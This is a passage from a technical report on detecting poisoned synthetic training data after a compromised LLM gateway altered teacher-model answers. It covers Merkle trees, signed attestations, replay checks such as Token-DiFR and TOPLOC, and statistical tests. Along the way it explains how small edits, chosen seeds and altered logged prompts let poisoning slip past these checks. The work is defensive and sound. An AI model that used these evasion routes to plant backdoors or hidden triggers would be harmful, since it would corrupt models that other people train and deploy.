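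Someone who has only the root can check C if they are given the sample and two hashes, *d* and *ab*. They hash C to get *c*, combine it with *d* to get *cd*, combine that with *ab*, and compare the result with the root. They don't need to see A, B or D, so a data supplier could let a customer check a few samples without handing over the rest.

Each time the dataset doubles, checking one sample takes one more hash. The check takes three hashes in a dataset of eight samples and four in a dataset of 16. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 samples, so checking one sample from a dataset of a million takes about 20 hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so 20 of them take up 640 bytes. A tree that also covered the rejected candidates in the worked example would need 22 hashes per check.

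Like a list of hashes, the root is weak evidence if an attacker can replace it along with the data. If the team has published the root, the attacker cannot change the copies other people hold, and the altered dataset will not match them.

Publishing the root is also evidence of timing. Malicious code can write a false time in a provenance record, but a root published at noon proves that the samples under it existed by noon. If the malicious package did not reach the gateway until one o'clock, it cannot have altered those samples as the gateway handled them. In the worked example, a team that published hourly would publish 240 roots over the ten-day run. The six-hour exposure window could overlap at most seven of the hourly batches, or about 29,000 samples. A single root published at the end of the run would reveal later changes, but not changes made during the run.

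### A Merkle tree in a training pipeline

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built a Merkle tree for a dataset of about 9,600 traffic recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, each labelled with one of six vehicle types. Dahme first showed that changing just 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made the trained model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings, so errors on them barely affected overall accuracy.

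In Dahme's tree, each sample's hash covers its identifier, its label, the hash of its sound file and the hash of the processed version that the model trains on. The team signs the root, and the training program rebuilds the tree before it loads any data. When Dahme gave the program a list with altered labels, the root did not match and the program stopped. Checking one recording would need 14 hashes. Dahme does not report how long the full check takes, and did not try it on a larger dataset or on generated text.

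Dahme overstates the case when he concludes that cryptographic checks of this kind are the only reliable defence. By his own account, measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would also reveal the changed labels. His software also builds the tree after it has processed the recordings, so a label changed earlier would go into the tree as if it were correct. He proposes that every earlier stage sign its output too, which would expose changes made between stages but not a change made by the annotation software itself before the first signature.

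Dahme suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. One of his examples is git, the version-control system that GitHub uses. Git is a weak choice if the log has only one copy, because a repository's owner can rewrite its history. Jensen and Wang mention that LiteLLM rewrote its history in May 2026 to remove the file containing its master key. The attacker who took over the owner's account in October could have removed a published root the same way.

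### Signed statements about each step

An attestation is a signed statement that a given step produced a given output from given inputs, with a hash of each input and output. It can therefore identify who made a dataset and how, which a published root does not.

In-toto is an open framework for linking attestations into a chain. If the attestation for testing a package records one hash and the attestation for publishing it records another, somebody replaced the package in between. A generation pipeline could use the same method. The program that collects the teacher's answers would sign a hash of them, the parser would sign hashes of its input and output, and each later step would do the same up to the finished dataset.

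SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for how far users can rely on provenance records for software builds. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs a record of where the source code came from and which process built it. This can expose an impostor who publishes a package under a familiar name but has no signed record tracing it to the real project's repository. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build, so that one build cannot tamper with the next and code running inside a build cannot reach the signing key.

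Signing usually requires a secret key, which the team must protect for as long as people rely on its signatures. Sigstore, a free public service, removes the need to store one. A build job proves its identity with a temporary token from the site that runs it, such as GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and the job signs with a temporary key.

Sigstore also records the signature in a public transparency log. The log is itself a Merkle tree, so if its operator changes an old entry, the log will no longer match the roots that other people have saved. A project can watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. The log does not block fraudulent signatures, and it helps detect them only if someone checks it.

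### How far this extends to datasets

A team can already sign a dataset with these tools, since a signature works on the hash of any file. Describing how the dataset came about is harder. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent the lineage of AI artifacts, which may have many parents, involve random steps and pass between companies. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS save fixed versions of a dataset that a training run can refer to. A team can use them to establish which version it trained on, but not whether the software that generated that version had been compromised.

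In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* jointly with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to keep provenance records for training data in a signed, append-only database. Whoever revises the data should sign the new version, using a method that quantum computers are not expected to break. Before each training run, the team should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

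The guidance mainly covers data that an organisation collects or buys. It recommends signing a dataset when it enters the organisation's systems, but a malicious gateway would have altered generated answers before then. The agencies also suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier that had never investigated its gateway could honestly sign such a certificate.

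The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published newer guidance on 6 March 2026, 18 days before the first malicious LiteLLM release. The Centre describes it as an expansion of an earlier publication, prepared with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers the whole AI supply chain and refers readers to the 2025 guidance for details about data.

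The New Zealand edition of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) warns that hashes and signatures verify data only against the published source and do not cover changes made before publication. More robust methods, which would show every change since a dataset's creation, "are being developed". The agencies also advise organisations to favour real data over generated data because generation can introduce bias, not because someone might tamper with it.

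### Valid records of altered data

Suppose the team in the worked example had recorded every item in the table above, built a Merkle tree every hour, and signed and published each root. The malicious gateway would still have altered 250 answers before any other program received them. The pipeline would have recorded the altered answers as the raw responses, hashed them and put them in the tree. All the signatures would be valid and every hash would match, because nobody changed the data after the pipeline recorded it.

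A record can also be wrong from the start. In many pipelines, the code that writes it gets the model's name, the settings and the response from the gateway, so a compromised gateway can give it false values.

Signatures have the same weakness when an attacker controls the signing system, as happened twice in 2026. In the TanStack attack in May, attackers got their code into the project's release job and used the job's identity to sign through Sigstore. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the resulting attestations correctly identified the repository, the build service and the release process. Users could not distinguish them from the attestations on TanStack's genuine packages.

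The second case was LiteLLM's malicious release in October. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff had planned to sign releases with Cosign, a Sigstore tool, so that users could detect a malicious release even if attackers stole the publishing credentials. Dholakia later wrote in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that all release images were signed. Signatures would have helped against a repeat of March, when the attackers bypassed the release process, but in October that process itself signed the malicious version.

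Users could have looked for other clues. The release jobs that published the malicious TanStack packages ended in failure, and according to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have revealed the attack within minutes. At LiteLLM, the attacker pointed the release process at a different source repository. An attestation naming that repository would have been accurate and its signature valid, so users would have had to compare the repository with the official one to notice the change.

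Some reports said the TanStack packages had attestations at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this because the build service did not isolate its builds, and argues that a service meeting the Level 3 requirements would have stopped the attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is sound for this method of attack, which depended on one build job tampering with another. Isolation would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker had the owner's permissions and could change what the release process built.

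LiteLLM replaced its signing key after the October attack, and in November it switched to signing without a stored key, so a thief can no longer copy a key and use it elsewhere. But the TanStack attackers obtained valid signatures from a system that already worked this way, so the change would not stop someone who again took control of the release process. SLSA acknowledges that with stronger isolation "the trust root moves rather than disappears". Users no longer have to trust every developer on a project, but they do have to trust whoever runs the build service.

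### Evidence from outside the pipeline

To detect answers altered by the gateway, the team needs a record that the gateway could not influence. It has four main options.

| Option | What it can reveal | Main cost | Whom the team must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate recorder | Answers that changed after the recorder copied them | Another system to run and secure | Whoever runs the recorder, and its software |
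| Provider's log of responses | Changes to the request, the model or the answer | Long storage of possibly sensitive text | The model provider |
| Signed responses | The same changes, without a stored log | New work by providers and gateway developers | The provider and the security of its signing key |
| Trusted hardware | Which program ran | Special processors and engineering time | The chip maker and whoever wrote the program |

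**A separate recorder** has to sit between the gateway and the provider, where it receives each answer, saves a copy and passes it on. Monitoring network traffic would not be enough, because the gateway encrypts its connection. Since every answer passes through the recorder, it is a second gateway that could alter answers itself. It is safer than the first only if it is much simpler, because a small program that copies text and relies on few outside packages gives an attacker less to compromise. If it shares a dependency with the main gateway, one malicious release could affect both.

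With full copies, the team could compare all 25,000 suspect samples with the originals, identify the 250 altered ones and restore them. If the recorder kept only hashes, the team could still identify the altered samples but would have to generate replacements. Full copies need a lot of storage in very large projects. At about four bytes per token, the 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity model would take up about 32 terabytes.

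A separate record also does little to shorten an attack if nobody reads it. In October, the attacker tried and failed to get a change to LiteLLM's release process approved, then used the owner's token to override the restrictions. Jensen and Wang call this the noisier approach, meaning it was more conspicuous in the audit logs. LiteLLM still took about 80 minutes to notice the malicious release.

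Companies that buy data have a different problem, because the records belong to the supplier. SLSA describes a possible solution for software, in which a verifier that both sides trust examines all the evidence and signs a single summary. A data supplier could use the same arrangement to avoid showing its prompts to customers. The supplier would have to pay for the verification, and the customer would depend on the verifier's competence and honesty.

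**The provider's log** is the strongest evidence about the teacher's answers, because the provider has each answer before any gateway does. It would also contain the prompt the provider received, which would expose an added instruction. If the gateway had sent the request to a different model, the log would have no matching entry. But it would not reveal a tampered filter, a changed label or an edit to a stored file.

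The team has to download the log on a clean machine, since a malicious gateway could alter the log on the way as easily as it altered the answers. The provider may also have deleted its copies by the time a supply-chain compromise is discovered, which can take weeks, particularly if the customer asked it not to keep sensitive data. The provider could reduce this privacy problem by keeping only a hash of each answer, but the team could then check an answer only if it had saved it exactly as the provider sent it, before the gateway converted it to another format.

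**Signed responses** would work without a log. The provider would sign each answer before sending it, and the team could check the signature later on clean software. The gateway could not forge the signature without the provider's secret key. The signature would have to cover the prompt, the model, the settings and the time along with the answer. Otherwise a malicious gateway could add an instruction to the prompt, or attach a genuine answer to the wrong question, without invalidating the signature.

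Even if the provider signed its answers, the team would need the provider's bill to catch a gateway that requested several answers and passed on only the one the attacker preferred, since every answer would have a valid signature. Signing takes far less computation than generating an answer, so the main obstacle is adoption. Providers would have to offer signatures, and gateways would have to pass on the signed original along with their converted version. The team would also have to trust the provider to sign the name of the model that answered.

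**Trusted hardware** is a processor that can run a program in a protected area of memory, called a secure enclave, which other software on the machine cannot read or change. The processor signs a statement containing a hash of the program, so an outsider can confirm which program ran. The NSA recommends secure enclaves for processing sensitive data. Cesarano and Monperrus call the approach promising for verifying how a developer trained a model, but note that it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. A gateway or a filter is a much smaller program, so protecting one should be more practical.

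An enclave would protect a clean gateway from malware elsewhere on the same machine, but not from the gateway's own dependencies, which run inside the enclave too. If a team had installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 in an enclave, the processor would have signed an accurate statement that this version was running. Once the team learned that the version was malicious, it could have used the statement to find the exposed samples, but not to tell which answers the gateway had altered.

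## Can the data be regenerated and compared?

Replay means running a recorded generation step again on clean software and comparing the new result with the stored one. If the step always gives the same output for the same input, a difference shows that something changed. Most pipeline steps are this consistent, but the teacher model often isn't, and the malicious gateway in the worked example altered the teacher's answers.

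### Steps that reproduce exactly

Filling in a prompt template, parsing a response, removing duplicates and applying a fixed rule are ordinary text processing. Cesarano and Monperrus note that format conversion also typically gives identical output for identical input. Rerunning these steps from the saved raw responses and comparing hashes takes little enough compute to cover all 3.1 million candidates in the worked example.

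A clean rerun can differ from the original data for reasons other than tampering. Deduplication depends on the order of the candidates, so the team has to keep the original order. If software picked the topics at random, the rerun needs the same random seed. A newer parser may handle a stray space differently, and a filter that calls an outside service may get a different reply. To separate these causes from tampering, the team can first replay samples generated before the exposure window. If those match exactly and samples from the window do not, a configuration mistake is a less likely explanation.

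This kind of replay would expose a tampered parser, filter rule or stored file, but none of the 250 altered answers, because the saved raw responses already contain the alterations. The team has to query the teacher again to find those answers.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

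The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to work out how likely each token is, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different probabilities.

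The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the graphics chip (GPU) divides the additions among its cores to suit the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If a request is alone in its batch, one core adds *a* to *b*, another adds *c* to *d*, and the chip combines the two results. If there are four requests, each core has enough work without splitting a sum, so a single core adds all four numbers in turn. Other customers' requests can therefore change an answer without any of their text leaking into it.

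Thinking Machines Lab showed that cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed for differences between runs, is not the main cause. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time. The output can change with the batch size, which varies from moment to moment and which a customer can't see or control.

A tiny change in probability flips the model's choice of token only when two tokens are almost tied. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that such flips are rare at temperature zero and happen at near-ties. *LLM-42* (2026) found that two runs mostly choose the same next token as long as their text so far is the same. After the first different token, the model is continuing a different text, and the answers drift apart. Long answers are therefore much harder to reproduce. If each token had a 0.1% chance of flipping,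 about 61% of 500-token answers would match exactly, but fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers would.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the type or number of GPUs could also change answers significantly, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem at higher temperatures, because the model applies the same random numbers to slightly different probabilities.

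### Making generation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, taking 55 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model, or 42 seconds after the company improved one of them.

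Popular serving programs now offer this as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, and describes a per-request random seed that makes answers repeatable above temperature zero. SGLang's option did not initially cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but its *Deterministic Inference* page now includes an example with one. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page lists support for chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

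The slowdown can be much greater for large models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. At that rate, a ten-day generation run would take more than 38 days on the same hardware. Their system, CoRun, keeps the faster standard kernels and pads every batch to one fixed size when generating tokens, so the kernels always add in the same order. In one test, a single generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. MarginGate saves time by rechecking only the steps where two tokens are nearly tied, which were 15% to 19% of steps in two models, but it works only at temperature zero.

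For a small pipeline, the simplest option is to run the teacher locally, one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) observed that a local model run this way with a fixed random seed reproduces its outputs exactly.

None of these methods guarantees the same answer on different equipment. CoRun's guarantee holds only if the hardware, software, number format and division of work between GPUs all stay the same. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU matched exactly, but an older type gave slightly different values. A team should also test the option with its own teacher before relying on it. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025), a student report, tested the first version of vLLM's code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant.

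The data can be regenerated and compared only if the team used repeatable generation in the original run. Turning it on after a compromise does not help with existing data, because the original server added numbers in orders that nobody recorded.

Repeatable generation could also help with reinforcement learning, where a team may not have saved the model's attempts and their rewards. LMSYS combined SGLang's option with repeatable training, and two separate runs gave identical curves. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports reproducing 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A team with this setup could repeat a suspect training run on clean software. If the new model's parameters matched the old ones exactly, tampering would be very unlikely to have affected the training. The check would take as much computation as the original run.

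### Checking recorded tokens instead of regenerating them

A team can check an answer without regenerating it, by testing whether the teacher would have chosen each token given the recorded text before it. An early difference does not invalidate the later comparisons, because each one starts from the recorded text.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, present a method of this kind called Token-DiFR. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the server gives every possible token a score, adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The check has four steps:

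1. Run the prompt and the recorded answer through a clean copy of the teacher in a single pass. This gives a score for every possible token at every position.
2. Recreate the random numbers from the recorded random seed, multiply them by the temperature and add them to the scores. The token with the highest total is the one the teacher should have chosen.
3. Subtract the recorded token's total from the highest total. The difference is zero if they are the same token.
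4. Cap very large differences, average the results over many tokens and compare the average with a threshold set on clean data.

Suppose the teacher in the SQL pipeline is choosing the second word of "List paid invoices" at a temperature of 1. "Paid" has a score of 4.00 and a random number of 0.39, so its total is 4.39. "Open" has a score of 3.50 and a random number of 0.90, so its total is 4.40 and the teacher should choose "open". If the recorded word is "paid", its total is only 0.01 lower than that of "open", which rounding could explain. If the recorded word is "void", with a total of 1.20, the difference is 3.20, and rounding is a much less likely explanation.

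Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts. In clean vLLM runs on various GPU setups, at least 97% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished a heavily compressed version of the teacher from the real one almost perfectly. When the server used the wrong random seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, because most tokens in a text are almost certain regardless of the random numbers. On the hardest of the three models, 100 tokens were enough to detect the wrong seed almost every time, but ten were often too few.

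The check takes less GPU time than generation because a GPU can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, often three to five times as fast as it generates them. It also requires nothing from the server beyond what a good provenance record contains.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that must be set up before the data is generated. While the teacher is writing, the server takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer after every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. It encodes their positions and sizes as a 258-byte polynomial. To check an answer, the verifier runs it through a clean teacher and compares the new values with those the polynomial gives. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

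In the tests, clean answers had at most 28 such differences across different GPUs and software. Answers written with an altered prompt had at least 67, even when the change was a short instruction to praise tacos. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these experiments. The fingerprints would take about 4 kilobytes for a 500-token answer and about 4 gigabytes for the million samples in the worked example.

Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, uses it to check data that strangers generate on their own computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. For a later dataset of four million samples, the company added a check on the random choices, similar to Token-DiFR's. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 cases, and says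 that checking an answer typically took a twenty-fifth as much computation as generating it again. It gives no figure for dishonest answers that passed.

Cryptography offers a stricter guarantee, since a server can produce a mathematical proof that it ran a particular model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run in which generating, proving and checking a single answer took about 13.9 hours, even though the server proved only five of the computation's 163 parts. At that speed, 25,000 samples would take one machine about 40 years.

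### What these checks miss

| Tampering | Replay that can reveal it | How it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rewritten after generation | Token-DiFR or TOPLOC | The change is only a word or two |
| Different teacher | Token-DiFR or TOPLOC | The substitute is a slightly fine-tuned copy |
| Instruction added to the prompt | Token-DiFR or TOPLOC, with the intended prompt | The verifier uses the prompt from the gateway's log |
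| Best of several answers chosen | Token-DiFR, if the team fixed the random seed in advance | The malicious code could choose the seed |
| Biased choice among good samples | A rerun of the filter on all candidates | The team did not save the rejects, or the grader is a language model |

Regenerating the answers can miss altered prompts if the team uses the prompts that the compromised software logged. Suppose the gateway added a sentence to a prompt and then logged the longer version. The teacher would give the same answer to that longer prompt again, so the check would pass. The team should instead rebuild each prompt from its own template and seed on clean software, so that any effect of the extra sentence shows up as a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues saw something similar when they tested five public services offering the same Llama model. Two of the services that scored poorly used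 an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

Token-DiFR could help against hidden preferences, such as those in *Phantom Transfer*, because it compares the answers with what the teacher would have written without the hidden instruction. The team therefore does not need to guess the attacker's target. But each answer may differ only slightly, so the team might have to combine results from many answers to see the effect. Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect than the ones they tested.

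Small edits are hard to detect because averaging hides them. If an attacker inserts "not" into a 500-token answer, the other 499 tokens may still match. The team could instead look for single tokens that the teacher should never have been able to choose, but these also appear in clean data because rounding can push a token just past the sampler's cut-off. In clean runs of the Llama model, they made up about 0.05% of tokens. At that rate, more than a fifth of clean 500-token answers would contain at least one. The team can reduce these false alarms by checking how far past the cut-off each token was.

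If malicious code chooses among several genuine answers, the answer it keeps will still match the random seed that produced it. The team can prevent this by calculating each seed from something the gateway cannot change, such as the sample's number, and rejecting answers that don't match the calculated seed. Jaghouar and colleagues used a similar rule to assign questions, so that contributors could not pick the easy ones.

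TOPLOC on its own does not check the teacher's random choices. A dishonest server could take any text, run it through the real model and produce a valid fingerprint. A malicious gateway would find this harder, because it normally has no copy of the teacher. If the gateway changed an answer, the server's fingerprint would no longer match.

### When the teacher is closed or no longer available

Token-DiFR and TOPLOC both require the teacher's parameters, which companies do not release for closed models. A team that used a closed teacher can only send the prompt again. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, and that some leading models no longer accept a temperature setting. It therefore reports how often replays match instead of claiming to reproduce the original.

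A match rate can reveal widespread tampering, but it is a poor way to find 250 altered answers among 25,000. Suppose two clean runs give the same short answer 40% of the time. If altered answers never match, the match rate in the exposure window would fall to 39.6%. Even if the team replayed every sample in the window, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 0.3 percentage points, so the team could not confidently attribute the 0.4-point drop to tampering. Long answers would almost never match, whether or not they had been altered.

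The provider of a closed model could run the check itself, since it has the parameters. It would need the random seed and settings for each request, and the team would have to trust the result. If the provider kept its original responses, comparing the suspect samples with those would be simpler. Without the provider's help, the team can only compare the suspect samples as a group with a group of clean ones.

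If the teacher is an open model, the team can download it and check the answers, even if a commercial service ran it. This works if the service accepted a random seed and used a sampling method the team can reproduce. Without the seed, the team can still measure how likely the teacher was to produce the recorded tokens. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this method needs five to ten times as many samples as the seeded check to detect some changes, such as compression. An attacker can also evade it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks normal.

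Once a provider retires a closed model, the team can no longer send it the prompts again, and a newer model's answers would differ for reasons unrelated to tampering. With an open teacher, the team can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the parameters and the serving software. This is a good reason to choose an open teacher over a slightly better closed one when the data might need checking later.

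### How many samples to replay

If replay is expensive, the team can check a random selection. Let *p* be the share of samples that somebody altered and *n* the number the team replays. Each replayed sample has a probability of 1 − *p* of being unaltered. If replay always reveals an alteration, the probability that the team finds none is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

In the worked example, 1% of the samples in the exposure window are altered. The probability of finding no altered sample in 299 replays is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so the team needs about 300 replays for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the team didn't narrow down the window first, it would have to sample from the whole dataset, where altered samples are 40 times rarer, and would need about 12,000 replays.

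The team doesn't know *p*, so it has to decide how small an attack it wants to catch. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 samples were enough for a simple trigger.

| Altered samples | Where the team looks | Replays for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25,000 in the window | 300 |
| 50 | 25,000 in the window | 1,500 |
| 250 | 1,000,000 in the dataset | 12,000 |
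| 50 | 1,000,000 in the dataset | 60,000 |

Finding no altered samples in 300 replays therefore suggests only that fewer than 1% of the samples in the window are altered. That could still be 200 samples, which is more than enough for a trigger.

These figures also assume that replay never misses an alteration. If it reveals only 60% of altered samples, the team needs about 500 replays in the window instead of 300. If the attacker used a method that replay cannot reveal, such as choosing among genuine answers without a fixed random seed, extra replays do not help.

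False mismatches can make clean data look altered. Suppose 1% of samples were altered and the check wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 300 replays, the team would expect about three real alterations and three false alarms, with no immediate way to tell them apart. Even if all the data were clean, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch would not prove tampering.

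At the false positive rate that Prime Intellect reported, a team would have about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm in 300 replays. If it checked all 25,000 samples in the window, it would expect fewer than one false alarm. Regenerating the text and looking for exact matches would produce more than 9,600 false alarms if 39% of clean 500-token answers changed on their own, as in the earlier illustration. The team should measure its own false positive rate on samples from before the window, then recheck each flagged sample on the same type of GPU that generated the original.

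Finding one altered sample is much easier than finding them all. The 300 replays would find about three of the 250 altered samples, which is enough to show that the gateway changed data but leaves about 247 in the dataset. For a 95% chance of finding every one, the team would have to replay 24,995 of the 25,000 samples. Even a check that caught 99% of alterations would probably miss two or three and have only an 8% chance of catching all 250.

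It often makes sense to replay the whole window anyway. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. If each sample has 1,000 tokens and processing costs $3 per million tokens, replaying the window costs $75 and replaying the whole dataset costs $3,000. At the same price, replaying the 8 trillion synthetic tokens behind Arcee's Trinity model would cost $24 million, so a team with a dataset that large would have to narrow down the suspect samples first or replay only a random selection.

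## What can statistical tests detect, and what do they miss?

A team that can't replay its suspect samples, perhaps because the teacher is a closed model, can still compare them as a group with samples it trusts. A two-sample test estimates whether two collections of data could have come from the same source. It has three steps:

1. Choose a clean reference. In the worked example, this is the 975,000 samples generated outside the exposure window.
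2. Choose a measure of difference, such as how often a certain word appears or how long the answers are.
3. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. This probability is the *p*-value.

The test depends on the reference data being clean. If a thief used a stolen key to make the same change throughout the stored dataset, both groups would contain the change and the test would not detect it.

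### How large a change has to be

Suppose all 250 altered answers recommend a particular software library, and 10% of the 24,750 clean answers in the window do too. Then 2,725 of the 25,000 answers recommend it (250 altered and 2,475 clean), so the rate rises from 10% to 10.9%.

The rate would also vary a little by chance. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a feature with rate *p* in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ samples, it is:

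standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The standard error here is about 0.19 percentage points, so the rise of 0.9 points is about 4.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in 350,000 comparisons, and the team would notice the rise.

If the attacker had altered only 50 answers, the rate would rise to 10.18%, or about 0.9 standard errors above the reference. Chance produces a difference at least that large about 35% of the time, so the test would probably miss it. Yet 50 altered answers can be enough to train a model to respond to a simple trigger.

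More clean data would hardly help. Nearly all the chance variation comes from the small window, so even with unlimited clean data for comparison, the rise from 250 altered answers would still be about 4.7 standard errors. Knowing when the window occurred helps much more. If the team instead compared the whole dataset with a separate clean one of the same size, the same 250 answers would raise the rate by only half a standard error.

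Rare features are much easier to detect than common ones. The table gives the rise in standard errors when every altered sample has the feature. A common threshold for a suspicious result is about two standard errors.

| Clean samples with the feature | 250 altered samples | 50 altered samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 15.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 49 | 9.9 |

An attacker who adds an unusual phrase to 50 answers leaves a clear statistical trace, provided the team counts that phrase. The trace is much weaker if the attacker instead makes answers slightly more favourable to something.

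### Searching without knowing the feature

The team usually won't know what the attacker changed, so it might test 1,000 features, such as words, topics and formats. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of them would look suspicious even in clean data. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The team then flags a feature only if its *p*-value is below 0.005%, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.1 standard errors.

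With the correction, the team would need about 260 altered answers for an 80% chance of detecting the library recommendation if it tested 1,000 features, less than twice the 150 or so it would need if it tested only that one. The correction lowers the chance of detection from over 99% to about 73% when 250 answers are altered, and from about 16% to 0.1% when only 50 are.

In a similar search, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that language models do not mention, and applied the Bonferroni correction because it tested many concepts. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs per concept, it could reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 percentage points. A team that tested a random 2,000 samples from the window would therefore be unlikely to notice a rise of 0.9 points, so it should test all 25,000.

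Another option is to combine the evidence from all the tests into one result. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this with the Cauchy combination test, which gives very small *p*-values so much weight that a few can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. This makes the test suitable for detecting tampering that affects only a few features, but a positive result does not identify which ones.

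Neither method helps if the relevant feature is missing from the list. The team could search the suspect samples for new features, but it can't fairly test a pattern on the same samples in which it noticed the pattern. It has to search half of the window and test what it finds on the other half, which would reduce the library signal from 4.7 to about 3.3 standard errors.

### Comparing whole texts

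Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares texts as a whole, so the team doesn't have to choose individual features. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. If the two groups come from the same source, a clean text should be as similar to a suspect text as texts within each group are to one another. The formula is:

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

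Here *x* and *x*′ are two clean texts, *y* and *y*′ are two suspect texts, *k* is the kernel and E means the average over many pairs. Suppose the kernel counts the positions at which two 50-token answers have the same token. If pairs within each group match at 20 positions on average, and pairs of one clean and one suspect answer match at 18, then MMD² is 20 + 20 − 36 = 4. If the mixed pairs also matched at 20 positions, MMD² would be zero.

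To find out whether 4 is surprisingly large, the team pools the texts, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates MMD² again. It repeats this shuffle many times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the original. With 1,000 shuffles, the team can't establish a *p*-value much below 0.1%, so testing 1,000 features this way with the Bonferroni correction would take at least 20,000 shuffles per feature.

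Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this use of MMD in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check whether a commercial service was running the model it advertised. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and collected an average of ten answers per snippet. With the kernel that counts matching positions, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of the model. A kernel that recognised only identical answers did worse, since small samples rarely contain the same answer twice. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services and flagged 11, at less than $1 per audit.

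In those power experiments, the change affected every answer. If it affects only a share ε of them, the suspect group's average position moves only ε times as far. MMD² measures the square of that distance, so it is multiplied by ε². With 1% of answers altered, it is one ten-thousandth of its full value. A difference that takes 250 answers to detect when all of them have changed would then take roughly 2.5 million, and the window contains only 25,000.

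In later experiments, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*) mixed answers from a large model with answers from a compressed version of it. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is how often it would mistakenly flag a service that used only the large model.

### Tests that suit stored data better

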